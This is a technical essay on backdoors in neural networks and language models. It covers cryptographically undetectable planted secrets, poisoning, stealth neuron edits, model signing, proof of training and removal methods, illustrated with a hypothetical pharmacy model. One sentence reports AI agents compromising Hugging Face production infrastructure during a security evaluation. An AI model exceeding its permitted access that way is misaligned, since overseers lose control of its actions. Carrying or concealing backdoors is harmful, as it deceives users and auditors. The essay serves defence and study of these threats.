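- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

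The trainer keeps a secret vector $z$, a list of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer maps $z$ almost to zero, so the later layers receive nearly the same values for any input $x$ as for $x+z$. Adding $z$ therefore changes every coordinate of the input but barely changes the network's output.

This secret doesn't let the trainer choose the network's answer, so it couldn't make the pharmacy's model recommend a particular dose. It is more useful against systems that compare inputs. Suppose the pharmacy identifies pills by checking whether the network gives a customer's photograph nearly the same output as a stored one. The trainer could produce a visibly altered photograph that still counts as a match.

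The proof that outsiders can't do the same uses each condition. The first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, so if fractions were allowed, anyone could find two inputs with identical outputs by solving linear equations. Allowing only whole numbers makes this a hard lattice problem. The bi-Lipschitz condition keeps later layers from bringing distant points together, so any two inputs with nearly identical final outputs must already be close after the first layer. Finding such a pair would therefore solve the lattice problem.

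The total variation distance between honest and tampered networks is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This part of the theorem needs no hardness assumption. The power of the secret grows in the other direction. The ratio between the closest outputs an outsider can find and those the trainer can produce is at least of order

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

again up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. This bound does assume that the lattice problem is hard.

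### Where concentration enters the proof

For a given first layer $A$, let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s that would work as a secret. Honest first layers have such vectors too, but nobody knows them. The dishonest process favours matrices with many, and produces each matrix with the honest probability density multiplied by $N(A)$ and divided by its average. If every matrix had the same number of possible secrets, the two processes would be identical. The proof therefore has to show that $N(A)$ is concentrated around its mean, and it uses the bound

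$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\ln\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}}.$$

The average of $N^2$ counts pairs of secrets that work for the same matrix. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two secret vectors in a pair, the probability that both work is at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$ times what it would be if the two events were independent. Random vectors in $n$ dimensions are nearly at right angles, with $|\rho|$ typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so this factor averages roughly $1+m/(2n)$. The bound then gives a distance of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{m/n}$. Rarer pairs with smaller angles account for the logarithmic factor in the full theorem.

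The near-perpendicularity that hides a trigger from a validation set therefore also hides this secret from an auditor, though not completely. Each pair of nearly perpendicular vectors contributes very little, but there are so many that $N(A)$ varies noticeably from one matrix to the next.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test can exploit this. The auditor adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, and the total is slightly lower on average in a tampered network. In the paper's demonstration, the first layer compresses a 784-pixel picture of clothing to 256 numbers. By direct calculation, the expected total is 200,704 for an honest layer and about 256 lower for a tampered one, with a standard deviation of 634. The test would be right about 58 percent of the time on one network. If a trainer supplied 25 networks, either all honest or all tampered and each with its own first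 layer, the test would be right about 84 percent of the time.

For that demonstration, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues do not determine the actual distance. For the theorem to guarantee a distance near 0.01, the first layer would need thousands of inputs for every output. Cryptographers usually require much stronger secrecy than this, with a detector's advantage shrinking faster than any fixed power of the size.

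The paper's measurements of the secret's power fall outside the theorem's range. For a layer with $n = 100$ inputs and $m = 10$ outputs, the planted secret produced an output of $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. The theorem's statistical guarantee only covers secrets with outputs down to roughly $2^{-n/m}$, which is about 0.001 for this layer. With a much stronger secret, an algorithm with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of network apart. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient algorithm could, but they haven't proved it.

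### How far the proofs reach

None of the white-box theorems by Goldwasser, Choudhary and Bogdanov and their colleagues covers a large language model such as the pharmacy's. A language model's first layer is trained, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues require it to stay random. Llama 3 also rescales its feature vectors before the last step, so two vectors that differ only in length give the same output, which the bi-Lipschitz condition normally rules out. Even an ordinary image classifier with ten classes fails that condition because its last layer compresses its input, so the demonstration network produces a list of numbers for each picture instead of a label. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers and leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, where inputs can't change by small amounts.

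One white-box theorem does cover language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals only what it computes. This scrambling is far too slow for practical use. The theorem also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, and a buyer who received an ordinary language model containing one would have good reason to ask about it.

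*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the defender when a language model's backdoor is made by poisoning. It considers a tamperer whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the tamperer can't install it.

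Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the tamperer and the defender both succeeded. When recovering the key amounted to solving a hard lattice problem, both did no better than chance. No setting produced a working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

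Kaneko's theorem requires the defender to have inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless, which might come from investigating an incident. An auditor with only a suspicion about a model has no such inputs, and the theorem is about reconstructing a known backdoor rather than discovering an unknown one. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 theorems.

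Detection depends as much on having a trusted original as on the type of network. Goldwasser, Bogdanov and their colleagues consider a trainer who builds the backdoor in from the start. The pharmacy's redistributor starts from a model someone else published, so the pharmacy can compare the two files. None of the theorems shows that a stealth edit to a few neurons is undetectable in the weights, and the auditors in the tests by Zeng and colleagues found many such edits even without an original for comparison.

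The guarantees of computational undetectability are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as the dimension grows without limit. A problem that is hard at large sizes can be easy at small ones, as factoring is for a number like 15. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers widen. They can't say how fast, because the planted clique conjecture doesn't specify a rate, and some algorithms for sparse PCA are already considerably faster than exhaustive search.

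In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested one of the 2022 constructions at small scale with ordinary scientific software. The tampered classifier was 68.8 percent accurate and a clean one 68.4 percent. The real key changed 87 percent of the predictions, and a fake key changed 49 percent, about what chance would give. With different parameters, the real key changed more than 99 percent of them.

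Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no difference between the tampered and clean models. But these tests were general-purpose. The inputs had at most 128 dimensions, and a detector designed for this backdoor might do better at that size. Collins and colleagues caution that the lattice problem has not been shown to be hard at that scale. They also point out that the tamperer adds the same offset to an input each time they use the key, so an owner who keeps logs might spot it across otherwise unrelated requests.

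### Whether the assumptions still hold

The black-box result has the weakest assumption. It requires only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is enough for digital signatures to exist. The white-box results of 2022 and Choudhary and colleagues' theorem require lattice problems or sparse PCA to be hard, and an efficient algorithm for the relevant problem would remove the guarantee.

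The limit on detection in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem would still hold if someone found a fast way to produce inputs with nearly identical outputs. But the trainer's secret would lose its value, because others could produce such inputs without it. They could do so in honest networks as well, so finding a pair wouldn't show that a network had been tampered with.

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but the evidence is better for lattices than for planted clique. Governments and companies are adopting encryption based on lattice problems to withstand quantum computers, so many people have tried to break them, and breaking them would matter far beyond machine learning. In September 2026 Collins and colleagues still called the lattice assumption an open conjecture that deserves further attack, and Kaneko's October paper still uses a lattice problem as its example of a rule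 nobody can learn. No widely used encryption depends on planted clique, so people have less reason to attack it. Choudhary and colleagues, writing in May 2026, rely on the widely held belief that no efficient algorithm can solve it.

### Using a backdoor to prove ownership

A trainer can also use a secret that only they can know to show that they trained a model. In the version by Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer reveals $z$, and a judge runs the network on $z$ and on a list of zeros. The judge accepts the claim if the two outputs are nearly identical, and doesn't need the weights. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even with access to all the weights.

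Once the trainer has revealed $z$, anyone can repeat the claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest solving this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the trainer convince a judge that they know $z$ without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical here because the check is simple. The theorem does not guarantee that the mark survives if a thief alters the first layer.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, build ownership marks from digital signatures instead. A separate component beside the network checks each input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. An owner who suspects a rival service runs a stolen copy can give an independent auditor signed inputs to submit. The same component can restrict correct answers to authorised users, and can give each customer a different signature so the owner can tell who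 leaked a copy.

Because the mark is outside the network, fine-tuning doesn't erase it. The guarantees hold only against someone who can query the model but can't inspect it. A thief who has the files could look for the component and remove it. The mark also doesn't stop a rival from training a new network on the original's answers. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate.

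A buyer who accepts a mark in the weights has to trust the trainer, because the vector that proves ownership also lets the trainer produce inputs with nearly identical outputs whenever they like.

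## Protecting the weights and removing tampering that was not found

A cryptographic hash, the fingerprint described earlier, can reveal weight tampering without any test of the model's behaviour. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its hash under SHA-256, a common standard. A stealth edit that would go undetected in a billion test questions still changes the hash, whatever the dimension of the feature vectors. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* recommends hashing for models that an owner has downloaded from a safe and trusted source. The source must be trusted because a hash taken after the tampering will match the tampered file.

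### Signing a model and checking it again

Suppose the pharmacy chain has a model it trusts. Its engineers hash every file the model needs, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They put the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the manifest is genuine and that the files still match it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard that works this way, with one signature for the whole manifest.

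The manifest has to cover the network's structure as well as its weights, because a hash of the weights alone could miss hidden behaviour that a tamperer builds into the structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes such behaviour, which survives pruning and retraining.

The engineers then put the model in storage that its servers can read but not change, and keep the private key on a separate device. They check the signature whenever a server loads the model. Checking the file doesn't cover the copy in the server's memory, so the 2021 paper also suggests hashing the network while it runs.

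Each authorised correction needs a new signature. The engineers verify the current version, apply the correction, test the result and sign a new manifest that names the previous version. The old version still has a valid signature, so a tamperer could reinstall it and bring back the wrong painkiller dose. To prevent this, the servers should accept only versions on a current list.

The check also has to establish who signed the model, because a tamperer can produce a valid signature for an altered model with their own key. In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, Mihai Maruseac says that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, has Llama models from several uploaders besides Meta. Some came from security researchers who wanted to show that a familiar name is no protection. Users should decide in advance whose signature to accept.

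Some sites check signatures themselves and show a "verified" badge, but the badge is only as trustworthy as the site. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure during a security evaluation. Users who check the publisher's signature directly don't have to rely on the site.

Model signing has been only partly adopted. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. According to OpenSSF, by July 2026 the model-sharing site Kaggle had upload software that created signatures and servers that verified them. Google (2025) planned to build signing into machine-learning frameworks, the software that loads and runs models. In the podcast, Maruseac still describes automatic checks by frameworks such as PyTorch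 as a future possibility, so most owners have to run the check themselves.

### Where signatures stop

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since a particular party signed it, so it doesn't protect against an insider who alters the weights before the file is signed. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training then resumed. If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid.

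A supplier who plants a backdoor during training can also sign the tampered model. The signature identifies who is responsible, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

A signature on the original model also doesn't cover altered copies. Zeng and colleagues point out that people often run a quantised, fine-tuned or merged version instead of the official release. Quantisation rounds the weights to make the file smaller, and merging combines the weights of several models. Both change the hash. As with an in-place correction, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the change was legitimate.

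### Accounting for legitimate changes

A build record lists the inputs, software and settings that produced a file. If the maker signs the record, a buyer can trace a quantised model back to a signed original. In July 2026 the OpenSSF format allowed only one signed record per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. The working group planned to combine the records in the format's second version. One early proposal put each record on its own line, but someone could then delete a line unnoticed.

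The maker of a build record can lie, but if the conversion is repeatable, the pharmacy doesn't have to trust the maker. It takes the signed original, runs the declared quantisation with the same software and settings, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the file it received. A match shows that the conversion added nothing. The same check works for merges if every input is available. However, once the pharmacy has repeated the conversion, it can use its own copy instead of the one it received.

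Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. In proof of training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the examples and random numbers used in each stretch of training. A checker repeats some of the stretches and accepts results that match the saved weights within a tolerance.

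A checker who reruns only part of training can miss a single edit. If someone altered the weights during one of 1,000 stretches of training, rerunning 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of including that stretch. Starting with stretches in which a few neurons changed abruptly should improve the odds, since a stealth edit changes a few weights by a large amount. The checker should also confirm that the final saved state is identical to the released file, which rules out an edit after training.

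Proof of training shows that the declared process produced the weights, but the process itself may be unsafe. The proof would not detect poisoned training examples or the 2022 backdoors that need only tampered random numbers. Drawing those numbers from a source that the trainer can't control would stop the 2022 backdoors, but not the poisoned examples.

Two-person control stops an insider from changing and releasing a model alone, because a release needs signatures from two people with separate keys. It works only if the second person checks independently. A person can't tell whether a file is correct by reading its hash, so the second engineer has to rebuild the file from the approved inputs and confirm that the hashes match.

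### Fine-tuning a model that may be tampered with

When no trusted copy exists and inspection is inconclusive, an owner can act as if the model has been tampered with. The simplest response is to fine-tune it on clean data and hope that any hidden behaviour fades.

Choudhary and colleagues tried this on their tampered image classifiers by retraining the fully connected layers, which contained the backdoor, for 20 passes over a clean set one percent the size of the original training data. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after retraining.

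| Data and network | Before fine-tuning | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% |

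The same ConvNet design lost almost all of its backdoor on traffic signs but none of it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the ConvNet's ordinary accuracy rose from 74.1 to 79.1 percent after one pass, close to the clean model's 80.2 percent, while the trigger kept working. An owner who checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the treatment had worked.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found a similar split between types of attack. It tested fine-tuning and two related methods on image classifiers trained on poisoned data, and counted a backdoor as removed if its trigger worked at most 5 percent of the time. All 33 attempts succeeded against BadNets, an early attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, but only 1 of 69 attempts succeeded against four other attacks. Even for BadNets, the result depended on the set-up. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in 11 of 11 models in one set-up,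 but in only 1 of 8 in another that used a different network and less poisoned data.

These backdoors were spread over many weights, so the failure rates may not apply to a stealth edit. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its effect on the training error. A planted neuron that outputs exactly zero on every training example has no effect on that error, so the training gives no reason to change it. But changes to earlier layers can move the trigger's feature vector, and a shift of more than 5.7 degrees would take it outside a narrow detector's cap. Fine-tuning might therefore accidentally disable a stealth edit, or the owner's narrow corrections.

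### The cost of treating clean models

Benchmarks usually report how much accuracy a defence costs on a tampered model. An owner who treats models without knowing which are tampered with will mostly be treating clean ones. If a model is tampered with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{tampered}},$$

which is almost exactly $c_{\text{clean}}$ when tampering is rare.

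Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a clean model loses by training a near-identical twin of each BadNets model with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor. Seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU). The eighth lowered it by 33 points and ruined most of the twins it was tried on. SAU lowered accuracy by 1.39 points on tampered models but 2.70 on clean ones, so the usual figure, measured on tampered models, would understate the loss for most owners.

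The amount of clean data matters too. A clean model lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the network, when the defender had 1 percent of the clean data, and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Someone who downloads a model usually has little of its training data, so they can expect a loss closer to 3.79 points.

### Pruning and added noise

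Pruning looks well suited to removing a planted neuron that stays silent on ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues agree that such neurons are candidates for pruning but caution that a given pruning rule may not remove them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) points out that most earlier pruning methods were for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and that fine-tuning generally leaves some backdoor behaviour in language models.

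A correction inside the model is also inactive on ordinary inputs. A rule that removes inactive neurons could therefore remove the pharmacy's repair along with the planted dose, so the pharmacy would have to reapply and retest every correction after pruning.

Pruning before release also leaves a tamperer fewer spare neurons to replace, but even a small layer can still have one. In the 2021 MNIST experiments, removing the least important neuron from a layer changed no validation answers in over 90 percent of networks when the layer had 400 neurons, and in over 60 percent when it had only 10.

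Concentration of measure makes random noise in the weights a poor way to switch off a planted neuron. The detector described earlier has 4,096 coordinates and a threshold $\theta$ of 0.005. Noise a tenth as long as its weight vector would be almost at right angles to the trigger's feature vector, so it would typically change the inner product by only $0.1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.0016. The trigger clears the threshold by 0.005, so it would still activate the neuron more than 99.9 percent of the time. Noise in earlier layers could move the trigger's feature vector out of the cap, but it would also disturb the features of every other question. The backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues works even though its construction already includes random noise.

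### Removal with a guarantee

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that tampering can be removed even when it is impossible to detect. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers, with wraparound like a clock, gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find $x+y$, a wrapper picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. The $u$ cancels out, so the result is $x+y$ when all three answers are right. This happens about 61 percent of the time, so the majority of 101 attempts is wrong only about 1 percent of the time. Sabotaging the program's answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ has almost no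 effect, because the wrapper rarely uses the program to add those two numbers directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine learning when the correct answers have a known structure. If these answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, a wrapper can clean one answer at a time. For some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, it can produce a whole clean model. Neither method needs access to the weights. A malicious supplier can't violate the assumptions, because they are about the true answers and not the model.

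The guarantee is that the output will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and accurate on average, though individual answers may still be wrong. The guarantee doesn't apply to the pharmacy's model, because the maximum dose of a medicine isn't a simple mathematical function of the words in a question.

A related method, randomised smoothing, asks the model about several slightly altered versions of an input and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it fails against backdoors in general, since a tamperer can corrupt the answers to all of those versions. But a narrow stealth edit leaves the answers to the altered versions unchanged. If the pharmacy reworded each question several times and took the majority answer, a trigger that depends on exact spelling would probably be outvoted, and so would any of the pharmacy's own corrections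 that recognise only one wording.

### Removal from language models

Several recent methods try to remove a language model's backdoor without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B also weakened others. The proposed defence is to plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes any unknown ones.

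Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *BackFlush* and report that triggers then worked about 1 percent of the time, with about 99 percent accuracy on clean inputs. The method first compares a model with a clean baseline to determine whether it needs treatment, but the owner of an unknown model may not have a baseline. The tests used backdoors from fine-tuning on poisoned data, so the 1 percent figure doesn't cover a direct edit to a few neurons. Rachapudi and colleagues also found that a standard way of unlearning the planted data erased the model's ownership watermark, which relies on a similar link between a secret input and a response, so they had to develop a gentler unlearning method.

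Removal becomes easier after an incident. *Patcher*, a method by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), starts from one reported failure. It measures how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the harmful response, treats the most influential words as the likely trigger, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes another targeted method, which requires knowing the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Both methods are a reason for the pharmacy to log the exact text of every question, because a customer's complaint about a dangerous dose is far more useful with the prompt that produced it.

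### Lowering the feature dimension

If high dimension lets a tamperer isolate one input, a model with fewer dimensions might be safer. The 2021 paper therefore recommends narrower layers, and its MNIST experiments partly support this. When the researchers added a neuron, all 20 attempts passed the validation set. Only 10 passed after they projected the features onto fewer dimensions, but all 20 passed again when they doubled the allowed distance between the trigger's features and those of the image it started from. When they replaced a neuron instead, the count fell from 17 to 8 and then returned to 17.

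The paper's bound on detection explains the recovery. In the earlier example with 200 dimensions and $c=0.3$, one test had at most about a 1 in 126,000 chance of exposing the trigger. Reducing the dimension to 43 raises that limit to about 1 in 35. But $c$ grows in proportion to the trigger's distance from the centre, and if the tamperer can double $c$ to 0.6, the limit falls back to about 1 in 115,000. Moving the trigger farther out also makes its features less like those of its target.

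The researchers projected the features instead of retraining a narrower network, so the experiment doesn't show how a model designed with fewer dimensions would behave. Such a model might also be less accurate.

Lower intrinsic dimension would weaken the guarantee for the owner's corrections. By the selectivity bound, a drop of 10 multiplies the worst-case misfire rate by 32. For the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a fall from 20 to 10 would raise that rate from 0.07 to 2.2 percent, or from at most 700 to at most 22,000 wrong interventions in a million questions. The tamperer can compensate by choosing a more distant trigger, but the pharmacy can't, because its customers decide how to ask about the painkiller.

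### Limiting what the model can do

All these measures can fail together, so the owner should also limit the damage a tampered model can do. Zeng and colleagues studied AI agents, which are models that run commands and use other software. They showed that a very short planted command can be enough to download and run a much larger program. The harm therefore depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit. They advise keeping passwords and sensitive files out of the agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring approval before it changes files or sends data out.

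The pharmacy's model can be dangerous without such permissions, simply by giving a wrong dose. Ordinary software can compare every dose in an answer with a pharmacist-approved table and block the answer if they differ. This works for any trigger, including one nobody has thought of, because it checks only the output. It won't catch harmful advice that contains no number, such as telling a customer to ignore a symptom. For topics such as symptoms, the model could pass the question to a pharmacist.

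### Three owners

Three hypothetical companies each answer a million medical questions a month. One trained its own model, another downloaded an official release, and a third uses a fine-tuned copy from an unknown uploader.

A removal treatment that lowers accuracy by one percentage point would add about 10,000 wrong answers a month. If the treatment works half the time and the probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000, it is worthwhile only if the planted response would do as much harm in a month as 20 million ordinary wrong answers. If the probability is 1 in 10, that number falls to 200,000. The one-point figure comes from image classifiers, so each company would have to measure the drop in its own models.

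A company that trained its own model is most exposed to tampering through its staff and its training data. It should record how it built the model, sign saved copies throughout training, and require two people to approve each release. Because it can compare the model with earlier versions it trusts, treating the model to remove tampering that was not found would probably do more harm than good.

The company with the official release should check the publisher's signature before first use and do any quantisation or fine-tuning itself. It should then sign its own version and check that signature at every load. These steps protect the company against everyone who handled the file after the publisher signed it, but not against the publisher, so the company still needs the dose check.

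The third company would do best to stop using the unknown copy. It can download the official base model, verify it and repeat the fine-tuning on its own data, so that it no longer relies on the unknown uploader. If it can't do that, it should ask for the declared base and the build record, compare the weights and have the model audited. Even if the audits described earlier found nothing, substantial doubt would remain. Fine-tuning on trusted data may be worth trying because it harmed clean classifiers so little, but the company can't count on it to work. Until it replaces the model, it should have a pharmacist approve every answer that could affect treatment.
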